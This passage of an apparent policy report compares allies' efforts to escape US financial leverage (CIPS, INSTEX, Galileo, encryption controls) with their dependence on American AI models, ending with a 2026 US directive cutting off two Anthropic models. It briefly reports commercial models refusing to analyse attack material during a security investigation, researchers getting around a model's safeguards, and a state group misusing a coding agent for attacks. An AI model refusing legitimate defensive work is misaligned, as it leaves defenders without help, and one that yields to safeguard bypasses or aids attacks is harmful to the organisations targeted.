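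China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, puts the yuan at 6% to 7% of global payments when CIPS and banks' internal networks are counted, as Ding (2026) reports in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*. SWIFT's own figure for August was 3.26%, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026). If Pan is right, SWIFT data miss about half of the yuan's use. Pan has a reason to overstate the yuan's share because his institution promotes the currency, but it is plausible that SWIFT's figure is too low.

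By the end of August 2026, nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions were doing business through CIPS, according to 华龙网's *规模稳步增长 服务更多场景* (2026). García Herrero still describes the yuan's foreign use as a closed loop, in which Chinese entities issue the bonds and buy most of them, and Chinese systems clear the payments. Such a loop protects China, but it gives a third country less protection than the totals suggest, because a bank in Brazil that loses access to dollars still has to find partners who want yuan.

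### INSTEX, the allies' attempt

When the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted the nuclear deal to survive. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for trade, so the deal depended on European firms continuing to trade with it. In August, their foreign ministers and the EU's foreign policy chief promised to keep financial channels with Iran open and to preserve Iran's oil and gas exports. In January 2019 the three governments founded a company for this purpose, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX). Seven more European states later became shareholders.

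INSTEX was meant to let firms trade without banks having to send money between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German company sells medicine worth €1 million to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian company buys pistachios worth €1 million from an Iranian grower. INSTEX has the Italian buyer pay the German seller, and its Iranian counterpart, STFI, has the hospital pay the grower.

This works only while the two flows match. Europe's main import from Iran had been oil, but those purchases ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled the waivers that allowed them. Without oil, Europe sold Iran far more than it bought. If European firms sell €10 million of goods and buy €4 million, somebody has to supply the missing €6 million in euros. European governments never worked out how to do that, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose author had co-written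 the first public proposal for such a company.

INSTEX completed only one transaction. In March 2020, fourteen months after its founding, it handled the sale of about €500,000 worth of blood-treatment medication to Iran. The three governments announced in the German Federal Foreign Office's *INSTEX successfully concludes first transaction* that more would follow, but none did. From 2021 the managers tried to turn the company into a bank with a French licence, but this effort stopped in early 2022, and the shareholders voted to dissolve INSTEX on 9 March 2023.

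Each side blamed the other. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) states that exporters, mainly of humanitarian goods, wanted to use the channel throughout and that Iran blocked every deal after the first. An Iranian spokesman told Financial Tribune, a Tehran newspaper, that the Europeans had never put in money or long-term credit. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Iran had accepted nuclear limits in return for an oil trade worth billions, so it had little reason to cooperate with a company that could handle only medicine and had no euros of its own.

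Larger European firms had left Iran before INSTEX opened, because of their exposure to the United States rather than the lack of a payment channel. The French oil company Total had signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. In May 2018 it announced that it would withdraw unless Washington granted a waiver. It explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that it had over $10 billion of capital in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project by then.

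Even if INSTEX had moved Total's money without using dollars, that calculation would have been the same. In the coercion model, Total's outside option was to do business without American banks, investors or assets, and INSTEX did not improve that option. EU trade with Iran fell by roughly three-quarters between 2017 and 2019.

The governments were half-hearted. Bourse & Bazaar describes junior officials in foreign ministries who knew little about trade finance and met resistance when they asked finance ministries and central banks for help. Many of those officials did not want to weaken American sanctions as such, even while ministers gave speeches about European economic sovereignty. INSTEX completed only one sale, of medicine, which American sanctions largely exempt, so it never tested whether Washington would punish a European state company for defying the sanctions.

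### The blocking statute and the fight over SWIFT's data

The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. It adopted the statute in 1996, after Congress passed laws against foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU also brought a case at the World Trade Organization. The United States responded by suspending the part of the Cuba law that worried Europeans most, which would have let Americans sue foreign firms over confiscated property. The suspension lasted until 2019.

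In August 2018 the EU added the restored Iran sanctions to the list, with much less effect. A company faced a European fine for leaving Iran and an American penalty for staying. The European fines vary by member state and authorities have rarely imposed them, whereas the American penalty could shut a firm out of its largest market. A company that wanted to leave could also usually give a commercial reason for doing so.

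The EU's highest court ruled on such a case in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The court ruled that a company may generally end a contract without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggests it is complying with the listed sanctions, it must prove it had another motive. This strengthened the statute, but the court added that judges must weigh the economic losses the company would suffer by keeping the contract, and the American threat is effective because of those losses.

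Europe did better in a dispute over surveillance. From October 2001 the US Treasury secretly subpoenaed payment records from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorist financing. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and European governments objected because the records included their citizens' data. In 2007 the United States agreed to use the records only against terrorism, delete them after five years and admit European monitors. SWIFT also split its processing so that European traffic no longer passed through the American centre. Under a 2010 agreement the Treasury can still request European data, but Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request.

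Here the allies stayed in the network instead of building another. They changed SWIFT's design and bargained for rules, and the cooperation against terrorist financing continued. They could do this because SWIFT is in Belgium and European banks own much of it. Europe had no comparable influence over the New York banks or the American market that determined the outcome in the Iran case.

### The digital euro and Wero

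Europe's current payment projects mostly concern a different dependence, on American card companies. International card schemes, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, process nearly two-thirds of card payments in the euro area, and most euro area countries have no national scheme. In 2024 a group of European banks launched Wero, a service for paying from one bank account to another by phone. The European Central Bank is preparing a digital euro, a form of central bank money for everyday electronic payments. In October 2025 it set a target of first issuing the digital euro in 2029, provided that EU legislators passed the necessary law in 2026.

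The ECB's first full report on a digital euro, in October 2020, mentioned dependence on foreign payment companies, but it gave at least as much attention to the decline of cash and the possible spread of private or foreign digital currencies. By March 2025 the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, was warning that this dependence exposed Europe to economic pressure and coercion. Fear of American leverage has become a more prominent argument for the digital euro, but the project did not start with it. The banks behind Wero also want to keep the fees and customer data that now go to the card companies.

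The fear has some basis, since Visa and Mastercard left Russia and American sanctions have reached individuals in Europe. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in 2025, has described losing the use of bank cards and of accounts with American companies. A digital euro would help if American card companies stopped serving European shops. It would do less for someone in Guillou's position if European banks refused to serve him to protect their own dollar business, and it would not have kept Total in Iran.

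### Statistical studies

Case histories tend to cover governments that reacted, for example by building a payment system, while statistical studies can also include governments that did not. The survey by Cipriani and colleagues provides only background, because it has no comparison group and does not measure how sanctions affected anyone's choice of network. Using the Global Sanctions Database, they count 52 new sanctions episodes in the 1950s and 257 in the 2010s, and the share that combined financial with trade measures rose from 12% to 42%. They judge that none of the alternatives to SWIFT had been especially successful by early 2023.

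In *Bucking the Buck* (2023), the political scientist Daniel McDowell combines data on American sanctions and central bank reserves with case histories. McDowell distinguishes anti-dollar policies, which are meant to reduce a country's reliance on the dollar, from de-dollarisation, which is the reduction itself. Governments that are under American sanctions, or expect to be, do adopt anti-dollar policies, but they find it easier to change their own reserves than to get private firms to stop trading in dollars.

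One of McDowell's cases is Turkey, a NATO member, which sold US government bonds and bought gold as its relations with Washington worsened. The case suggests that an ally that expects sanctions can move away from the dollar, as an adversary would. But Turkey was also heading into a currency crisis in 2018 and had other reasons to sell dollars, so the effect of sanctions is hard to isolate.

Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell studied gold more systematically in *Gold as International Reserves* (2023). Gold appeals to governments that fear sanctions because they can store it in their own vaults, without relying on a foreign bank. It is also easier to study than currency reserves, since many central banks publish their gold holdings but not which currencies they hold. The economists found 14 countries that had bought gold and raised its share of their reserves by at least five percentage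 points over two decades. All were emerging markets.

Across countries and years, countries held a larger share of their reserves in gold when they were under sanctions from the main reserve-issuing economies (the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan). The link seemed stronger when these economies imposed sanctions together. A country sanctioned only by the United States can move its reserves into euros or yen, but one sanctioned by all four has fewer alternatives. The main weakness of this evidence is that sanctions are not imposed at random. A government planning a conflict with the West may buy gold before it is sanctioned, which would produce a correlation even if the sanctions had no effect.

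*The Stealth Erosion of Dollar Dominance* (2022), an earlier paper by the same economists, examined where reserves went as the dollar's share fell from 71% in 1999 to 59% in 2021. About a quarter of the shift went into the yuan. The rest went into currencies of smaller economies such as Australia, Canada, South Korea and Sweden, most of them American allies. Reserve managers who wanted only better returns or more diversification might have made the same choice.

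The largest measured shift in payments comes from Russia. *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik, Peeva and Plekhanov, 2023) uses Russian customs records that list the currency of each import. The share of imports invoiced in yuan rose from 3% in 2021 to 20% in 2022. Some of that increase came from Russia buying more from China, but it still shows that a large economy can change the currencies it trades in within a year if it has lost most of its other options and has a big trading partner willing to help.

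### Where the dollar stands

A general flight from American leverage should appear in the totals, since they include allies, adversaries and everyone in between.

| Measure | Dollar | Euro | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official currency reserves, second quarter of 2026 | 56.7% | 20.6% | about 2% |
| Payments on SWIFT by value, June 2026 | 51% | 22% | under 3% |

The reserve figures for the dollar and the euro come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as reported in EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026) and ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026). The yuan's share, which has barely moved since 2016, comes from García Herrero, and the SWIFT figures come from FXC Intelligence.

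In February 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, the most dramatic demonstration so far that dollars and euros can become unusable overnight. The dollar's share of global reserves fell by a little over half a percentage point a year from 1999 to 2021, and it has fallen at about the same rate since. If the freeze had frightened reserve managers generally, the decline should have sped up.

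The IMF's currency shares leave out gold, so a central bank that swaps dollars for gold affects them less than one that swaps dollars for euros. They also cover only official reserves, which are a shrinking part of what states own abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) argues that governments have been moving dollars to state banks and pension funds. Japan's public pension fund alone has $986 billion in foreign assets, nearly as much as the country's $1.1 trillion in reserves.

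The dollar's share of payment value on SWIFT has risen since the end of 2020, when it was 39% and the euro's was 37%. Some of the shift is probably technical, because the euro area moved its main system for large payments to a new platform in 2023, which changed the euro messages that SWIFT counts. Outside Europe, exporters still tend to use the dollar out of habit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper estimates that countries other than the United States and those in the euro area invoice close to 60% of their exports in dollars or currencies pegged to the dollar, far more than the share they sell to Americans.

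The yuan has made its clearest gains in trade with China. It now settles close to 30% of China's goods trade, up from 12–13% in 2018. Its share of trade finance on SWIFT has risen from 2% in 2020 to the high single digits, the second-largest share of any currency. The Star's *As de-dollarisation trends persist, can the yuan take the euro's place?* (2026) reports that almost all trade between Russia and China is in the two countries' own currencies.

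Central banks have changed their reserve plans more than their actual reserves. *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of ninety central banks and wealth funds in which, for the first time, more planned to cut their dollars over the coming decade than to add to them. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l'or et l'euro* (2026) reports that 5% of central bank reserve managers were considering holding more dollars, 16% more euros and 32% more gold, and links the change to protectionism and unstable politics. Ten-year plans are easy to announce, but central bankers are cautious and this shift in their plans is new.

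### How quickly alternatives came, and who used them

Governments have regularly responded to financial coercion, or a credible threat of it, by creating alternative financial systems. Europe set up INSTEX within nine months of the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, and Russia and China each took about three years to open their systems, SPFS and CIPS. Opening these systems was easier than making them independent of SWIFT or widely used abroad. Eleven years after its launch, CIPS still needs SWIFT for many of its messages, and most SPFS traffic has been inside Russia.

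Use of alternative payment systems grew fastest where a government could order it, as with Russian bank cards, or where users had no other option left, as with Russia's imports. China also had the advantage of an economy so large that many foreign firms need yuan anyway. A country with none of these advantages is likely to end up with a system that sits mostly idle. Such a system can still be worth having as a backup, and low traffic in normal times does not prove that it would fail in an emergency.

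Adversaries moved furthest away from the networks because the networks offered them less and less. A Russian bank that SWIFT has disconnected loses nothing by joining SPFS. Total would have had to give up American finance to keep a gas project, so it gave up the project, as almost any company would have. European governments also share control of the system they might want to escape, since they wrote the rules that expelled Russian banks in 2022. They have responded to American pressure mostly with laws, negotiation and domestic payment projects.

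This fits Drezner's expectation that allies concede more readily than adversaries, but the evidence on allies is thin. INSTEX is one case, and it concerned a trade that mattered little to most European firms, so they lost little by complying. Turkey's turn to gold suggests that an ally's patience has limits. Nobody has yet cut a major ally's banks off from SWIFT or the dollar, so the existing cases show how allies behave when they can keep their access by conceding, but provide almost no evidence of what they would do after losing it.

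## How far the financial evidence carries over to AI models

Foreigners reach both payment systems and AI models through American companies, but some differences between the two make it easier for an ally to give up American models than the dollar, and others make it harder.

### Network effects and switching costs

A bank gains little from a payment system that its counterparties don't use, which is why Russia's SPFS has stayed mostly inside the country. A firm or ministry, however, can switch AI models without waiting for others to do the same. If a German insurer moves its claims handling from Claude to a model running in Frankfurt, its customers and reinsurers don't have to do anything.

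This weakens the doom loop in Clayton and colleagues' theory, which assumes that each departure makes the shared service less useful to those who stay. If a French ministry drops Claude, it still works as well as before in Italy. Use does give providers some advantage, though. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that they collect customers' conversations and corrections, which rivals cannot easily buy. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, leaves open how long that advantage lasts, because a competitor may be able to recover much of it by training on the leading model's answers.

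The market for running models also has no single hub like SWIFT. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the market's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for Hirschman's index, that is a fall from 0.46 to 0.21, close to the score for five equal suppliers. But using several suppliers protects an ally only if they answer to different governments, and the US government has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

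Switching costs are harder to judge. A simple program that calls one model through an API can often call another after a small change. Moving an agent that works inside a company's systems takes more work, because someone has to rebuild its permissions, its database connections and the tests tuned to one model's behavior. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also want a supplier they can hold liable, as Taboga notes, and downloaded weights do not come with one.

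The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Taboga cites a study of mid-2025 that found closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, although they cost around six times as much as open models with about 90% of their performance. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on OpenRouter, also found that demand responded little to price.

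Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 and 23% in July. Traffic to those models almost tripled over the same six months, so customers were mostly adding other models rather than abandoning American ones. Even so, no currency has lost share to a rival nearly that fast.

OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch easily, so its figures overstate how readily a ministry would move. Price may also explain much of the shift. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) estimates that an open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of price points in June and at 3% by the end of October. Village sells data tools and uses its own index, but a change that large suggests customers who left because of price could soon have a reason to return.

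### Building a model and downloading one

Governments found it fairly cheap to set up alternative payment systems but very hard to get anyone to use them. A domestic AI model as good as the best American one, by contrast, would attract users at once, but hardly any ally can afford to train one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a budget that covers such a run this year would cover less than a third of the cost of one next year.

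The financial evidence carries over less well to open-weight models, because finance has nothing like them. An Iranian bank could not replace dollar clearing with its own copy, because the system's usefulness came from the other banks in it. A government with the chips and staff to run an open-weight model can download one and use it as a fallback. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, needed such a fallback in July 2026 while investigating an attack. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse the attack material, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

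How much an ally gives up by relying on open-weight models depends on the task. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an ally that refuses Chinese weights is roughly three months further behind.

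The gap is wider in some specialised work. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills. In theoretical physics, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of six months to a year and warns that researchers restricted to open models would be at a disadvantage.

Measuring a model's lag in months can also obscure a large difference on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test in July 2026 in which AISI and CAISI tried Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 did not use any of the flaws to make the browser run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so for about twenty flaws on average. In the coercion model's terms, the elasticity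 of substitution is high for translating documents and low for finding ways through a browser's defences.

The open-weight fallback also depends on the Chinese and American governments. China could stop its firms from publishing their next models. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban would not have erased copies that allies already held, but it might have forced American cloud companies to stop running them.

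### Fallbacks that go out of date

A payment system built in 2015 can still move money in 2026, but AI models become outdated much faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. If all open releases stopped, a copy downloaded in early December 2026 would be about fifteen months behind the closed models by December 2027.

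The old copy would still work as it did before, which may be enough for sorting letters or summarising meetings. But a hospital defending its network may face attackers who have a newer model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore treat an older model as providing minimum protection, not parity. They add that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, an ally could train an equivalent of today's model with about an eighth of the computing power, but by then the leaders would have better models.

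Lasting independence is harder to achieve in AI models than in payments. Russia could build its card network once and then maintain it, but an ally that wants an up-to-date model of its own has to keep paying for new ones or relying on foreign releases.

### Chips, cloud services and foreign customers

China's payment system, CIPS, still sends many of its messages through SWIFT, and most domestic models similarly depend on foreign chips. According to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, argues that regulators have focused on models and paid too little attention to the more concentrated layers beneath them. An ally that replaces Claude with a French model on Amazon's servers still depends on an American company.

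Chips, however, exert pressure more slowly than an API. A developer can refuse a customer's next request within seconds, whereas an export ban on chips stops the next shipment but leaves installed chips running. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the general point that a chokepoint's power depends on market share, inventories and the time needed to build new capacity. An ally with its own data centre has a few years to find another supplier, while one that rents computing power may have no time. An ally also needs spare capacity. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model.

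Allies have some leverage in return. The American industry needs the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

American developers also have foreign revenue to lose. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. In Drezner's theory, a state coerces an ally only when it would lose little itself, so this revenue should make Washington more reluctant to threaten Europe as a whole. The revenue protects a small country much less, because cutting off Portugal alone would cost Anthropic very little. It also did not prevent the June directive, in which the government put a security concern ahead of the company's sales.

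### Who can see the prompts

A prompt can contain unreleased source code, a draft contract or a patient's notes, whereas a payment message shows who paid whom and how much. The Substack writer Okhodjaev observes that a bank using a foreign API to score its customers' credit is exposed every day their data cross the border, while a cutoff is rare. Surveillance (the panopticon effect) therefore gives allies a steadier reason to leave a foreign provider than the threat of a cutoff (the chokepoint effect).

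Foreign customers can reduce much of the risk of exposing their data without giving up American models. A bank can remove names before it sends a request, or run its most sensitive work on a model in its own building and pay for an American model for the rest. Europe handled SWIFT's records in a similar way, by changing where the data went and negotiating over who could read them.

Washington has the opposite incentive. A government cannot monitor the prompts of customers it has cut off, so if it values that information, it has a reason to keep foreign customers connected.

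The same visibility also helps with safety. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The requests passed through Anthropic's servers, but if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have noticed. A move to self-hosted models can therefore reduce what anyone knows about misuse, even if allied governments stay on good terms. A domestic model offered through an API avoids part of this loss because its provider can also look for misuse, but each country then sees only the misuse of its own models.

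### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is a closer precedent in some respects, since one ally controlled it and others used it freely. The United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal for civilians everywhere, Americans included, and reserved the accurate signal for its armed forces. President Clinton ended the practice from midnight on 1 May 2000 and promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). The United States kept the power to deny the service, and according to the government's *GPS SA Factsheet*, the military could now degrade the signal one region at a time.

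By then Europe was already planning its own satellite-navigation system. The European Commission's *Galileo* set out the project in February 1999, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives dependence on systems outside European control as the strategic motive. The Commission expected to need between €2.2 billion and €2.95 billion, according to CORDIS's *GALILEO involves Europe in a new generation of satellite-navigation services*.

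Business was a motive too. CORDIS's *Commission outlines strategy for European role in GNSS development* describes a worry that Europe would be left behind in a fast-growing market. Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002) reports that in March 2002, almost two years after the blurring ended, Commission officials were still warning of dependence on the American "monopoly" and of losses to high-tech industry. The officials wanted the project approved later that month, so they had a strong reason to sound alarmed.

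In September 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not have the blurring feature. The US government's page *Selective Availability* describes this as making the decision of 2000 permanent. It was close to the binding promise that Clayton and colleagues recommend, because the government couldn't turn on a feature the satellites didn't have. But the military still had other ways to deny the signal in a region, and Europe continued with Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016, nearly eighteen years after the Commission proposed it.

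Woodward and Rogoyski call the parallel between Galileo and AI close, and conclude that even a state's friends will duplicate a capability that it alone controls. Galileo supports the claim that fear of losing access makes allies want alternatives. It is weaker evidence that those alternatives then replace the original, because Europeans never stopped using GPS. A phone can receive both sets of signals at no extra cost, and it finds its position more reliably with more satellites. By contrast, a company that gives a task to a French model usually doesn't give the same task to Claude, and a French developer needs the revenue from such tasks to train its next model.

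Europe and the United States kept cooperating even though Galileo duplicated GPS. *Tripartite talks on launch of satellite project* (Cordes, 1999) reported that the Commission sought talks with Washington and Moscow from the start. A European Commission press release (1999) presented Galileo as a complement to GPS. The two sides did quarrel, mainly because one planned Galileo signal overlapped with a new American military signal, so jamming one would have disrupted the other. In June 2004 they signed an agreement under which Europe changed its plans, both sides made their civilian signals work together, and joint working groups handled the technical details.

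The two sides had a physical reason to settle that dispute, because satellites that share radio frequencies can interfere with each other. Two countries' AI models can run side by side without their developers or evaluators speaking to each other. Galileo shows that allies can keep cooperating after they duplicate a technology, but AI lacks one of the pressures that led them to cooperate.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

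For much of the 1990s, the American government regulated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad so that adversaries could not use it to keep their communications secret. American software companies often sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, commonly with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that a French researcher broke one in eight days in 1995 using idle computers.

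Woodward and Rogoyski recount how knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry lobbied against the controls, which the government had largely dismantled by 2000. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics.

Open-weight models resemble encryption in that anyone can copy them and send the copies across borders. Claude and GPT are different because customers never receive the weights. The encryption precedent therefore suggests that the US government would struggle to keep open-weight models away from anyone, but it is weak evidence about whether an order like the June directive can work.

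Selling foreigners weaker versions of products could return more easily than the encryption controls themselves. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that allies will receive delayed, monitored or revocable versions of American models, and that the closest allies will bargain for the best terms. A developer can weaken a model on its own servers for some customers and restore it later, which no 1990s software company could do with a disk it had already sold. The article argues that this leverage will last only while American models stay well ahead and the terms remain credible enough for allies to accept.

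Technical cooperation on encryption continued during the dispute. In 1997 NIST, the US standards agency that now houses CAISI, invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard. It published the candidates in August 1998, and cryptographers spent about two years attacking one another's designs in public. In October 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, which is now used around the world. This cooperation was easier because every design was public, whereas AI evaluators need a developer's permission to test a closed model in the same way.

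The weak export versions also did lasting damage to security. In 2015, fifteen years after the controls ended, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using the old, weak keys meant for foreigners.

### What precedents can establish

Galileo shows that close allies can be willing to spend billions to duplicate a service they could use for free, and that they can go on working together afterwards. A single case does not show how often this happens, and the well-known precedents probably make it seem more common than it is, because people write histories of the alternatives that governments built. Europe also depends on American phone software and cloud services, and for decades it mostly accepted this.

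Precedents are even less useful for predicting how quickly allies could find alternatives. Galileo took almost eighteen years to deliver its first services to Europe, whereas a well-equipped ministry could have an open-weight model running within days. Training a model that keeps up with the leading American ones might take longer than Galileo did, or never happen.

The differences between payments and models suggest that allies should find it easy to shift routine tasks to open-weight models, but much harder to replace American models in demanding work such as cyber defence, where a lag of a few months matters most. Protecting sensitive data gives allies a reason to shift routine tasks even if they never expect another cutoff. An ally could therefore move most of its everyday use to domestic models and still be badly hurt by losing access to the best American one.

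## The record of AI access being cut and bargained over

The June 2026 directive was the first use of export controls to cut off access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein. Earlier controls had covered chips and, briefly, model weights. One case can't establish a pattern, but this one is well documented, including in three letters from the Commerce Secretary and testimony to Congress. The records show fairly clearly that Washington got something from Anthropic in return for restoring access. It is less clear whether allied governments have conceded anything.

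### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and at first gave it only to its partners in Project Glasswing. In June it widened the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic also offered the EU access after weeks of talks.

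The executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the US government up to 30 days with new models before release, but expressly created no licence or permit. RUSI points out that the order still put the US government ahead of every other trusted partner and kept the threshold for covered models classified.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Officials tried and failed to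 get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The worldwide shutdown followed within hours.

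Some customers learned that their access had been cut only when their software stopped working. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, said that many automated processes had defaulted to the newest model and failed without warning. The EU lost its access to Mythos days after being offered it.

### What set it off

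David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown the government a serious flaw and that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. The more formal reason in Lutnick's letter was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter contained no facts to support this. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details.

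Anthropic then tested the reported technique and found that it exposed nothing unique to its new models. Eight other models, some older and cheaper, could reproduce the most serious result. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

A third explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. This rests on a single source, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), which mentions a report of the fear. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

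In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He credited such assessments to the testers at CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says, however, that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts could both be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a hole, but they make it hard to see what finding justified a worldwide order. The government has not published one.

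Personal hostility may have played a part. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to apply the same controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

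How an ally should protect itself depends on why the administration acted in June. If the administration was feuding with one company, buying from a second American developer would be reasonable protection. If it was reacting to what the model could do, the same might happen to any leading American model. Within two weeks the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests that a feud does not fully explain the June action.

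### The partial release and the lifting of controls

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. The annex named over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 even though the French government could not.

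The Commerce Department avoided having to check users' nationality by approving customers instead. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved customers "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The third letter came on 30 June and ended the controls on both models. It followed three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a copy seen by Reuters:

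- to look for security risks and address them before others find them;
- to cooperate with the US government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- to report malicious activity to the US government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not return to its foreign users at the same time. Although the licence requirement no longer applied, Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to more domestic and international Glasswing partners.

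### Did nationality checks come with it?

SC Media UK reports that Fable 5 returned after the introduction of a "nationality-verification regime". If the report is true, this regime would be the most important term of the settlement for allies, because it would let Anthropic shut out foreigners without shutting out Americans.

The other evidence points against it. Nationality checks are not among the three commitments, and Anthropic's announcement of the return does not mention them. The report probably stems from a change to Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 8 July. HSF Kramer noticed that the new policy lets the company collect citizenship and nationality data, and presumed the directive was the reason.

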